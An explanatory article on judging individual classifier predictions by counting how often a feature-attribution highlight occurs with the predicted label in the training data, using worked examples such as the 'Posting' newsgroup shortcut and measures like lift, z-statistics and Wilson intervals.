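# Judging a prediction by how often its highlighted pattern appears with the same label in the training data

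## Background: highlighted features and the data behind them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. It might label a message as spam or not spam, a molecule as toxic or harmless, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, developers collect examples whose labels they already know, called the training set, instead of writing the sorting rule by hand. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its answers on those examples mostly match the known labels. Developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training, called the held-out or test set, to measure what fraction of unfamiliar inputs the classifier gets right.

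That fraction describes the classifier on average, but a user often needs to act on one particular prediction. One way to judge that prediction is to find which part of the input led to it, then count how often that part appears in the training set with the predicted label. If a phrase occurred in 300 training messages and 290 of them were spam, the phrase gives some support to a prediction of "spam", while a phrase that never occurred in training gives none. The method can fail if the highlighted part isn't what led the model to its prediction, or if the count isn't relevant to the new case.

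### Scores for the parts of an input

The highlight usually comes from a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input for its contribution to one prediction. The parts may be words, patches of an image or entries in a patient's record. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the scores as dividing credit or blame for the prediction.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, observed that most classifiers gave a likely label without explaining why it applied to a particular case. They proposed measuring how the predicted probability changes when each feature changes slightly, and tried this on measurements of iris flowers. Some flowers differed from the species *Iris versicolor* because their petals were smaller, and others because their petals were larger. A single ranking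 of features for the whole dataset could not have shown this difference.

In a text example from *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016, a classifier gives the label "Atheism" a probability of 0.57 for a message from an internet discussion group. The word "Host" has a score of 0.14 and "NNTP" has a score of 0.12. If the scores are right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result is close to that.

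*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) names LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted methods for producing such scores. LIME takes a sentence such as "I hate this movie", deletes words at random to make variants ("I hate movie", "I this movie"), and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

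SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves with each. The order of revealing can matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders, and the resulting scores add up to the prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

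Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, φ₀ is the average output, and φ₁ to φ_M are the scores of the M features.

These numbers are only estimates of what the model used, and a different method may well have highlighted other words. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists among LIME's limitations that its scores can change with the way it generates the variants. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

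### The word "Posting"

The best-known case of looking up a highlighted word in the training data comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. In it, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to tell messages labelled "Christianity" from messages labelled "Atheism" by the words in them. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection from online discussion groups. The classifier got 94% of the held-out messages right.

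LIME then showed that the words behind one of the classifier's predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to religion. They come from the header, the block of technical information at the top of a message. In *LIME*, Ribeiro and colleagues report that "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples. Of those examples, 99% are in the class "Atheism" and only two are in "Christianity".

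The count makes the classifier's behaviour easy to understand. A rule that predicts "Atheism" whenever "Posting" occurs is right 99 times in 100 and applies to more than a fifth of the training set, without using the content of any message. An algorithm that reduces errors on the training set is therefore likely to learn it.

The same count becomes a reason for distrust once somebody recognises that the word comes from a header line. A header line reflects how a message travelled, and there is no reason to expect it to follow religious opinion outside this collection. Nobody could have learned this from the figures alone, because a word with a real connection to atheism might have had the same figures.

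Held-out accuracy could not show it either, because the test messages came from the same discussion groups and had the same quirk. "Posting" occurred in almost 20% of them, and again only two of those were in "Christianity". To test the classifier elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, while random guessing would give 50%. They also trained a version on data from which people had removed many of the words that do not generalize. That version did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. Deleting the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then picked up the names of frequent posters.

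### Three ways to state the count

"22% of training examples, 99% of them Atheism" contains two different fractions, and it helps to have names for them. Take a *pattern* to be a highlighted part of an input, defined precisely enough that other examples can be checked for it. If the training set has N examples, n of them contain the pattern, and k of those n carry the predicted label, then:

- support is n, the number of training examples that contain the pattern, whatever their label;
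- joint prevalence is k/N, the fraction of all training examples that contain the pattern and carry the predicted label;
- label share is k/n, the fraction with the predicted label among the examples that contain the pattern.

In the newsgroup data, about 216 of every 1,000 training messages contain "Posting", and about 214 of those 216 have the label "Atheism". The word's support is therefore about 21.6%, its joint prevalence with the label is about 21.4%, and its label share is about 99%.

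A label share means little without the label's overall frequency. If 99% of all the messages had been in "Atheism", any irrelevant word would have had a share of about 99%. A pattern is class-specific when it occurs with one label clearly more often than expected from that label's overall frequency, and there are statistical tests for deciding what counts as "clearly".

Joint prevalence and label share can point in opposite directions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for telltale patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. They drew a balanced sample, so each label made up a third of it. One pattern was simply that the two sentences have more than two words in common. Its label share for entailment is 39%, not far above a third, but it occurs in 88.5%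 of the entailment pairs, which works out to a joint prevalence of almost 30%. Another pattern has a word like "always" or "every" in the first sentence and one like "never" or "no" in the second. There the label share for contradiction is 83%, and the joint prevalence only about 0.3%. (Their paper uses the word "precision" for label share. The vocabulary varies a good deal between fields.)

### Used, class-specific, correct

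With "Posting" it is easy to run several things together. The model used the word, the word was class-specific in the training data, and for the message in the blog post the prediction was even correct, though "for the wrong reasons", as *LIME* puts it. So there are three questions to ask about a highlighted feature and its prediction:

- Did the model use the feature?
- Is the feature class-specific in the training data?
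- Is the prediction correct?

The "Posting" example happens to get three yeses. In general a yes to one of them does not bring the others with it.

An explanation can highlight a feature the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One way of calculating Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with the features the model did have. Another way gave it exactly zero. Chen and colleagues defend the first method for studying the process that produced the data and the second for understanding the model, but only the second is right about whether the model used body mass index.

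A pattern can also appear with only one label in the training data and still have no visible effect on the model. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built a training set of sound clips in which a clock could be heard in every clip labelled "Dog" and in no clip of any other class, so the clock's label share was 100%. They tested the trained classifier on dog clips with and without a clock, using a score for which guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.791 with the clock and 0.797 without. They did the same with women's voices in the clips labelled "Liquid", so the voices also had a label share of 100%. That classifier scored 0.847 with the voices and 0.579 without, so it had been depending on them heavily.

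The sentence-pair study makes the point with a single dataset and two models. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote sentence pairs so that a pattern disappeared while the correct label stayed the same, and measured how the predicted probabilities changed. They did this for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on the same data. One of the patterns puts a word like "all" in one sentence and a word like "none" in the other, and has a label share of 80% for contradiction. BERT used it and RoBERTa did not. The "always"/"never" pattern, at 83%, failed the test for both models, while the overlap pattern, at a mere 39%, passed for both and had the largest effect of all ten they examined. Label share is a property of the data, so it has the same value whichever model one happens to be asking about. It cannot settle what a model uses, and here it does not even put the patterns in the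 right order. (There is a converse too: a model can use a feature that has no association with the label at all.)

A prediction can be wrong even when the model uses the highlighted feature and that feature is specific to the predicted class. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then predicted "wolf" for pictures with snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. It misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf because it relied on the snow, which had a 100% label share for "wolf" in the training data. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing the explanations.

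A wrong answer can also rest on a sensible-looking feature. In the same paper, an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The highlighted region included the fretboard, which Ribeiro and colleagues found reassuring because the model was at least using part of the guitar. Both kinds of guitar have fretboards, so the label share for "electric guitar" would probably be modest, and a count might have given a useful warning about this prediction.

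### The procedure, step by step

In outline, judging a prediction from the training data goes like this:

1. Highlight. Run an attribution method on the prediction and take the part of the input with the highest scores.
2. Define. Turn that part into a pattern, a condition that any other example either meets or does not. For "Posting" the condition is that the word occurs in the message. Ravuru and Srivastava write theirs as short pieces of program code, so that a computer can evaluate them on every sentence pair in the same way.
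3. Match. Check every training example against the condition.
4. Count. Work out support, joint prevalence and label share, and compare the label share with the label's overall frequency.
5. Score. Convert the counts into an estimate of reliability, meaning how likely this one prediction is to be correct before anyone knows the true answer.

The procedure would give a message containing "Posting" a very high score for "Atheism", because the word appears in many training messages and 99% of them have that label. The score would be about right for another message from the same discussion groups, since the test messages show the same imbalance. It would be badly wrong for a web page that contains the word, even though the training counts are the same.

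## Turning a highlight into a pattern that can be counted

"Posting" was easy to look up because it is a single word, and a computer can check any message for a word. Most explanations are harder to look up. A heat map of a photograph gives a score to each small patch of that photograph only. It doesn't specify whether a second photograph must have the same colours in the same place, the same object anywhere in the frame, or something looser to count as a match. Similarly, a list of word scores ranks the words of one sentence but doesn't specify which of them must appear in another sentence, or whether they must be next to each other.

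Counting a highlighted pattern requires deciding where to cut off the scores, how to group the remaining features, and what condition another example must meet to contain the pattern. Different decisions give different counts, and sometimes opposite verdicts on the same prediction.

### Cutoff, grouping and condition

In a made-up example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative wrongly labels the sentence "Not even a superb cast can save this film" as positive. An attribution method gives "superb" a score of +0.30, "cast" +0.08 and "not" −0.10, with all the other words close to zero. The minus sign means that "not" pushed the classifier away from "positive".

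A cutoff of 0.2 keeps only "superb", while a cutoff of 0.05 also keeps "cast". If the cutoff applies to the absolute value of a score, it keeps "not" too. The next step is to group the remaining words. "Superb" and "cast" are adjacent and make a natural phrase, but two other words separate "not" from "superb", so a pattern containing "not" and "superb" has to allow for a gap. The last step is to write a condition that is either true or false of any review, such as that the review contains "superb" and "not" is one of the three words before it. The condition also has to cover details such as whether "superbly" counts.

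*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) has a convenient notation for this. For a condition c, the rule under examination is

c(x) ⇒ y = 1

meaning that whenever the condition holds, the label is 1. A training example follows the rule if the condition holds and its label is 1, and breaks the rule if the condition holds and its label is 0. Followers and breakers together make up the pattern's support, and the followers' fraction of that total is the label share. The paper is about explanations that consist of training examples, and it requires a good explanation to include breakers as well as followers. That is sensible for counting too, since a user who sees only the followers will think that the data agree completely.

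(Some explainers do part of the work themselves. Anchors, for example, returns an if-then rule instead of a list of scores.)

### How much of the sentence to keep

Suppose the film-review classifier learned from 10,000 reviews, half of them positive. The counts for its wrong prediction might look like this:

| Pattern | Reviews that contain it | Of these, positive | Label share for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
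| The whole sentence | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| "superb cast" | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| "superb" | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| "superb" with "not" among the three words before it | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| "a" | 9,900 | 4,950 | 50% |

All five patterns come from the same sentence. The whole sentence matches nothing in the training data, so it provides no evidence. The word "a" matches almost everything, so the predicted label is about as common among its matches as in the data overall. "Superb" supports the prediction because 80% of its matches have the predicted label, compared with 50% of all examples. "Superb" after "not" is evidence against the prediction because 25% of its matches have that label.

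Adding a requirement to a pattern can never raise its support, because every review that meets the longer condition also meets the shorter one. The label share can go up or down. A broad pattern gives a steady share, but it averages over reviews that may have little to do with the one being judged. For example, the 120 reviews with "superb" include both sincere praise and "not even a superb cast". A narrow pattern matches more relevant reviews but fewer of them, so a single review can change the share considerably. If seven of eight matching reviews are positive, one more negative review lowers the share from 87.5% to 78%.

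The pattern whose count correctly casts doubt on the prediction here includes "not", which has a negative score. A procedure that keeps only the highest positive scores would have dropped "not" and counted "superb", making a wrong prediction look well supported.

An analyst who tries several patterns and reports the one with the highest label share can find support for almost any prediction. Fixing the cutoff and the form of the condition before looking at any labels prevents this. The definition must include even small details. For example, the overlap pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on sentence pairs required more than two words in common, and requiring more than three would have made it a different pattern with different counts.

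### Ranges in a table

Each column in a table already has a fixed meaning, but it is hard to decide what range of values should count as a match. Suppose an explanation of a patient's risk prediction gives a high score to a systolic blood pressure of 163. Few other patients will have exactly 163, more will be between 155 and 170, and many more will be at least 140. The score applies only to the value 163 and doesn't show how far above or below it the same reasoning extends.

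Direction also matters, because a condition that mentions only "petal length" for the iris flowers would combine two opposite reasons, petals that are too small and petals that are too large. Columns also act together, so a blood pressure of 163 may mean something different at age 35 than at age 80. But each column added to the condition leaves fewer patients to count, just as each added word left fewer reviews.

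### Subgraphs

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). A molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. Graphs are usually classified with graph neural networks. Explainers for these networks often score individual edges, and the top-scoring edges of one molecule may form an odd-shaped piece that occurs in no other molecule.

Yu and Gao (2022) object in *MotifExplainer* that SubgraphX, an earlier method that searches a graph's possible subgraphs for the most important one, doesn't guarantee that the subgraph it returns recurs in other graphs. Their own method cuts every graph into standard pieces, called motifs, before scoring anything. For data without an established way of cutting, it finds all the cycles, merges cycles that share more than two nodes, and treats every edge outside a cycle as its own piece. This produced 148 different pieces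 from 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and 1,584 from 1,113 proteins. Pieces from a short common list are much more likely to appear in many graphs.

MotifExplainer then gives each of a graph's t pieces a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and keeps the pieces whose weight exceeds σ/t. The average weight is 1/t, so σ = 1 keeps every piece with above-average weight. On the mutation data, explanations contained about 60% of a molecule's edges at σ = 1 and about 20% at σ = 2. The model and the molecules were the same in both cases, so the cutoff alone determined which patterns could be looked up.

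Grouping into pieces didn't make the explanations less faithful to the model. Yu and Gao also built a version that weighted single edges in the same way. When they kept only the highlighted 30% or so of each molecule, the model's probability for the class fell by 0.166 on average with single edges and by 0.031 with whole pieces. The rule does have blind spots. A nitro group, one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms, is not a cycle, so the rule breaks it into separate bonds, and counting nitrogen–oxygen bonds is not the same as counting nitro groups. (For molecules, chemists have fragment definitions of their own that avoid this.)

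In *GOAt*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) measured how often highlights recur for several explainers. Their method writes the network's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. If one term is 10·A·B·C, where A, B and C are each 1 when a certain edge exists and 0 when it doesn't, then removing any one edge makes the term zero, so each edge receives 10/3. An edge's score is the sum of its shares over all terms.

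For each class, Lu and colleagues then ranked the resulting subgraphs by coverage, the percentage of graphs that a subgraph explains. They compared GOAt with PGExplainer, which trains a second model to select edges, with SubgraphX, and with RCExplainer, which is designed to select edges whose removal changes the prediction. One of the datasets, BA-2Motifs, is artificial: it has 1,000 random graphs, and the label depends on whether a graph has a five-node cycle or a small "house" attached to it. The other two contain molecules, with labels for causing mutations and for activity against cancer cells (NCI1). The coverage of each explainer's most common subgraph was as follows:

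| Explainer | Artificial: cycle | Artificial: house | Mutagenic | Not mutagenic | NCI1: class 0 | NCI1: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| SubgraphX | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| RCExplainer | 6.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| GOAt | 3.8% | 93.4% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

GOAt does very well on the house class, where three subgraphs account for every graph. On real molecules, no method gets above 4.3%. NCI1 has 4,110 molecules in two classes of about equal size, so RCExplainer's 0.05% is roughly one molecule, which means it gave hardly any two molecules of that class the same highlight.

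Coverage appears to count only the graphs whose own highlight is the subgraph, not all the graphs that contain it, so these figures are not joint prevalences. For example, every graph in the house class contains a house, whatever PGExplainer highlighted in it. A highlight with low coverage may still occur in many training graphs, and one has to search the graphs themselves to find out.

The cycle class has no common highlight even under GOAt. Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that, with only two classes, a network that recognises houses can assign everything else to the cycle class. If so, the network predicts a cycle because there is no house, and looking up highlighted subgraphs would not reveal this because a highlight cannot include an absent feature.

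Explainers should be tested on the subgraphs they show to users. *LogicXGNN* (2025) criticises earlier rule-based explainers for testing how well their rules match the model in terms of internal concepts, then illustrating each concept with an untested subgraph. A rule may match the model closely while the subgraph shown with it is meaningless. *LogicXGNN* therefore measures the match on the displayed subgraphs. A similar problem arises with patterns meant to represent a whole class. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that researchers mostly judge such patterns by how strongly the model responds to them, although a high-scoring pattern may be pathological. Looking up the pattern in the training graphs would at least show whether it ever occurs there.

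### Image regions and learned concepts

Unlike most words, a pixel doesn't mean anything by itself. A highlighted region of a photograph is larger, but its exact pixels will almost never recur, because two photographs of flamingos, for example, will differ in angle and lighting. Researchers therefore tend to compare images by the activations they produce inside the network.

In 2024 Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX. A concept here is whatever a single neuron in an inner layer responds to, for example feathers or the colour red. For every training image of a class, PCX calculates how much each concept contributed to the prediction. This turns each image into a list of contributions, ν. Images that the network recognises in similar ways have similar lists and form clusters, and PCX describes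 the clusters of class k with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

p_k(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each centre μ is a prototype, a typical way of arriving at that label. Each Σ describes the spread around its centre, and each λ is the weight of that cluster. For instance, one flamingo prototype represents flamingos in water.

For a new prediction, PCX measures how typical the mix of concepts is with log p_k(ν), a graded score, whereas the word lookup gave a count. The difference ν − μ shows where the prediction departs from the nearest prototype. In one example, a "flamingo" prediction relied on feathers about as much as the prototype did (0.3 percentage points more), but 2 points more on water and 3 points less on red. So the bird was rather pale and there was a lot of water, and the prediction's typicality score was slightly lower than usual.

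Recording which concepts the network used can give different results from recording which concepts are present. Dreyer and colleagues took eight related animal classes at a time and assigned each held-out image to the class of its nearest prototype. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Using contributions to the prediction, the assignments were correct 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the network. Using only each neuron's strongest response, whether or not it affected the prediction, they were correct 28% to 40% of the time.

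PCX can also flag images that belong to none of the classes. For networks trained to recognize bird species, it separated bird pictures from unrelated ones with an average score of 98.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A method based on the network's confidence scored 92.0. A competing method did slightly better than PCX for networks trained on two more general image collections.

A typical prediction can still be unsound. For the class "carton", the prototype's most important concept was a Chinese watermark across many of the training images. PCX would rate a new picture with the same watermark as typical.

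### Starting from the training images

All the methods so far start from a highlight on the new input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead highlight the training images, to find which parts of which images are most responsible for a given prediction. They adapted this idea from others' work on text.

The method first scores how much learning from a training image helps or harms the network on a test image. During training, each labeled image moves the network's parameters in a certain direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the training image's direction and the direction the test image would produce with its correct label. A score near 1 means that learning from the training image helps with the test image, and a score near −1 means that it does harm. The method then calculates how much this score would change if each pixel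 of the training image changed slightly, which gives a heat map on the training image. The heat map depends on the test image. For a training photograph with a person and a dog in it, the person lit up when the test image showed a person, and the dog lit up when it showed a dog.

To test whether the heat maps highlighted the right pixels, Bacha and George paired each of 50 test images with its 20 most helpful images from a reserve that the network had not yet trained on. They kept only the top-scoring pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with an average colour, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured its error on the test image. The error measure fell by 0.078 when they kept the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear when they kept 10% to 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%.

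In one of their examples, the network misclassified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian, which looks a little like the sheep, and one containing both a dog and a sheep, where the heat map highlighted the dog.

Looking up highlights may not explain a prediction that depends on something missing from the picture. In another example, a network was trained to tell sheep from cows, and the training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook their sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified pictures. Looking up similar regions in the training data would have found them under "sheep", which doesn't explain why the network answered "cow". It did so because the square was missing. Training feature attribution revealed this,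 because the most influential training images were sheep with red squares and the heat maps highlighted the squares.

Highlighting regions in a handful of images does not produce a count. A person still has to recognise what the regions have in common, write it as a condition ("has a red square in the bottom right corner") and check all the training images for it.

### Whether highlights for the same label agree

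A pattern taken from one explanation is more likely to recur if the explanations for a label are similar. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of this similarity, the Explanation Stability Score, in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They treat each input's SHAP scores as a vector and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of inputs with the same label. A value of 1 means that the SHAP scores are always in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no similarity on average.

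On test sentences from film reviews, the score was 0.20 for the language model RoBERTa, 0.11 for BERT and below 0.01 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When Sakib and colleagues replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, RoBERTa's score fell to 0.18 and BERT's to 0.095.

The models may have consistent reasons despite values this low, because the cosine compares the vectors entry by entry. A review that is positive because of "superb" and another that is positive because of "delightful" can get a low score even if the model treats both words as praise. Sakib and colleagues note that the measure also picks up any noise in SHAP. The low values are still a concern for a lookup, because an exact pattern from one review may be rare among the others.

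The highlight can also change with the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) considers sets of models that make equivalent predictions and defines a score for how well they agree in explaining a particular input. The paper calls this a reliability score, but it doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct. The test was to calculate the score from four models and see whether a fifth gave a matching explanation. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. For inputs with low scores, the choice of model may therefore decide which pattern gets looked up, even though the prediction is the same. Explaining the input with several models first is a reasonable precaution.

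### Exact and approximate matching

Exact matching counts a training example only if it fully meets the condition. Anyone can verify the result, the computation is simple enough to run on very large text collections, and the count doesn't depend on the model being examined.

The main problem with exact matching is that it misses variants of a pattern. "Superb cast" does not match "excellent cast" or "superb casting", and each synonym that Sakib and colleagues swapped in would have stopped an exact pattern containing the original word from matching. A count of zero may therefore mean only that the wording is new. Exact matching can also produce false matches, since "superb" matches in "not superb" as well. With graphs, the result depends on what has to be identical. The nodes in the artificial house-and-cycle data carry no information, so only the shape can be matched, but in molecules, matching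 on shape alone would confuse a ring of six carbon atoms with a ring that includes a nitrogen.

Approximate matching accepts examples that are similar enough, so it needs a similarity measure and another cutoff. It can recognise "excellent cast", or a flamingo from another angle. It fails when two things are similar in the wrong respect. Dreyer and colleagues found that a network labelled a blurry picture "Windsor tie", though the picture came from a collection unrelated to the training data. PCX accepted it as a normal member of the class because a concept for blur was important in both the picture and the prototype. Many training images of Windsor ties had low resolution, and the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

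The similarity in this case came from the same network that made the prediction. A network that associates blur with ties will also place blurry pictures close to pictures of ties, so the match repeats the mistake and is not independent evidence. Dreyer and colleagues noticed the flaw because PCX shows which concept produced the match. Measuring similarity with a different network would avoid this mistake, unless that network had learned the same association.

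## Measuring whether a pattern is specific to a class

A lookup gives the number n of training examples that contain a pattern, called its support, and the number k of those examples that have the predicted label. There are many ways to turn n and k into a measure of how specific the pattern is to the label, and they can rank the same patterns differently.

In another made-up set of 10,000 film reviews, half are positive. Pattern A, perhaps a phrase like "deeply moving", occurs in 40 reviews, 36 of them positive. Pattern B, perhaps a misspelt name, occurs in two reviews, both positive. Pattern C, perhaps an ordinary word like "family", occurs in 900 reviews, 540 of them positive.

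### Label share and lift

The label shares, k/n, are 0.90 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.60 for C. Lift compares the label share with the label's overall frequency in the data, known as the base rate and written p₀ here:

lift = (k/n) / p₀

With a base rate of 0.5, the lifts are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.2. A lift of 1 means the label is as common among the matches as in the data overall. Many papers use the logarithm of the lift, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which ranks patterns in the same order.

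Both measures rank B first based on only two reviews. This is very weak evidence, because two reviews chosen at random would both be positive a quarter of the time. Most datasets have this problem, since they contain many rare patterns and some will have a perfect share by luck. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that a strict ranking by PMI would return features that occur only once. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by adding arbitrary frequency cutoffs.

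### The z-statistic

Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test that takes the number of occurrences into account:

z = (k/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The numerator is the distance between the label share and p₀. The denominator is the typical size of that distance for a pattern with no connection to the label, and it shrinks as n grows. For A this gives 0.4/0.079, or about 5.1. For B it gives 1.4 and for C 6.0. About 95% of unconnected patterns have a z between −1.96 and 1.96, so B's value is unremarkable. (The formula is only an approximation, and a poor one for n = 2, but the exact calculation is the one-in-four chance above.)

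C now ranks first, although its label share is much closer to one half than A's. A's share is four times as far from the base rate (0.4 against 0.1), but z also grows with the square root of n, which is 30 for C and 6.3 for A, and this more than makes up for C's smaller distance. A high z can therefore come from a strong association or from a weak one with plenty of data. It measures how sure one can be that some association exists. If C were the only thing known about a review, a prediction of "positive" would be right six times in ten.

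The formula works for any condition that is either true or false of an example. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, applied it to single words, pairs of words, sentence length and the overlap between two sentences. They wanted artificial training data without associations between such features and the labels, so they threw out generated examples that contained the features with the highest z for their label. With their first generator, this removed about 85% of the examples.

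### Whether a single word should reveal the label

Gardner and colleagues based their test on the strong assumption that the task is a competency problem, which they define as one where no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, every word's label share should then be 0.5. They argue that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not infer "positive" from that word alone. On this view, if any word's z is too high to be due to chance, the dataset is flawed.

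They also have a simple model of how such flaws arise. Imagine a person who collects examples from an unbiased source, but who discards a negative example containing a certain word with probability r and draws another. The word's label share for "positive" then becomes

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0, the share is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Discarding a third of the negative examples would produce C's share of 0.60, and discarding eight ninths would produce A's 0.90. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays the same while z grows. In a quarter of the made-up reviews, C would occur about 225 times with a z of 3.0, compared with 6.0 in the full set. Gardner and colleagues saw the same effect in SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs for the entailment task. A random 24% of it contained many fewer significant words than the whole.

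The assumption is open to dispute. People do write "amazing" more often in positive reviews, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built to classify reviews accurately should use this. They object when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. Ravuru and Srivastava, by contrast, think sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. They also define an association as a difference from the label's base rate, whether or not the labels are equally common.

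The base rate is also the right comparison for judging a single prediction, because the aim is to know whether the prediction is correct. A high z is then evidence for the prediction, unless there is reason to think the association will not hold for the new input.

A weak association like C's may still affect a model. The SNLI words with the highest z include "for" and "to" for the label "neutral" (neither entailment nor contradiction), and "there" and "near" for "entailment". For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave them to a trained model one at a time with no other text. The high-z words raised the label's predicted probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, relative to the low-z words. On a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was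 only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect within a real sentence may be different.

### Allowing for small counts

An interval shows directly how much a label share might be off. The usual textbook interval fails for B, because it gives 1.00 plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. It consists of all the true shares that the z-test would not reject, given the counts. With p = k/n and c = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

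[p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)] / (1 + c²/n)

The interval is about 0.77 to 0.96 for A, 0.34 to 1.00 for B, and 0.57 to 0.63 for C. B appears in only two reviews, so it could still be a word that mostly occurs in negative reviews. Ranking by the lower end of the interval is cautious and puts A first, then C, then B.

Smoothing produces a single number by adding m imaginary examples, divided between the labels according to the base rate:

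smoothed share = (k + m·p₀) / (n + m)

With m = 2, B's share falls from 1.00 to 0.75, while A's falls only to 0.88 and C's stays at 0.60. With m = 10, B's share is 0.58, which puts it below C. The choice of m matters a good deal for rare patterns and hardly at all for common ones. (Hypothesis networks, a method for predicting whether chemicals cause mutations, have a formula of their own called the signal.)

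Another approach multiplies the logarithm of the lift by a measure of frequency. Local mutual information, or LMI, is k·log(lift). Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, argues that this favours common words too much, and replaces k with its logarithm. The results for the three patterns, using natural logarithms, are as follows:

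| Measure | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label share | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | B |
| Lift | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | B |
| z-statistic | 5.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 | C |
| LMI | 21.2 | 1.4 | 98.5 | C |
| LMI with log frequency | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | A |
| Lower end of Wilson interval | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.57 | A |

The measures also rank patterns differently on real data. Román Jaimes ranked pairs of adjacent words in SNLI by their association with contradiction, which has a base rate of about a third. LMI ranked "in the" first, with 33,127 occurrences and a label share of only 0.42. The log-frequency version ranked "nobody is" first, with 1,784 occurrences and a share of 1.00. Five of LMI's top 15 pairs had shares below 0.5, while all of the log-frequency version's top 15 had shares of at least 0.83. The z-statistic would rank "is sleeping" (3,737 occurrences, share 0.86, z about 68) above both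 "nobody is" (z about 60) and "in the" (z about 33).

A plausible explanation for "nobody is" is that people wrote the second sentence of each pair after reading a picture caption, and negation is an easy way to write a false one. For example, "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Together, patterns of this kind let a model that Román Jaimes trained on the second sentence alone be right 61.6% of the time, even though properly judging whether one sentence contradicts another requires reading both.

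### Classes of unequal size

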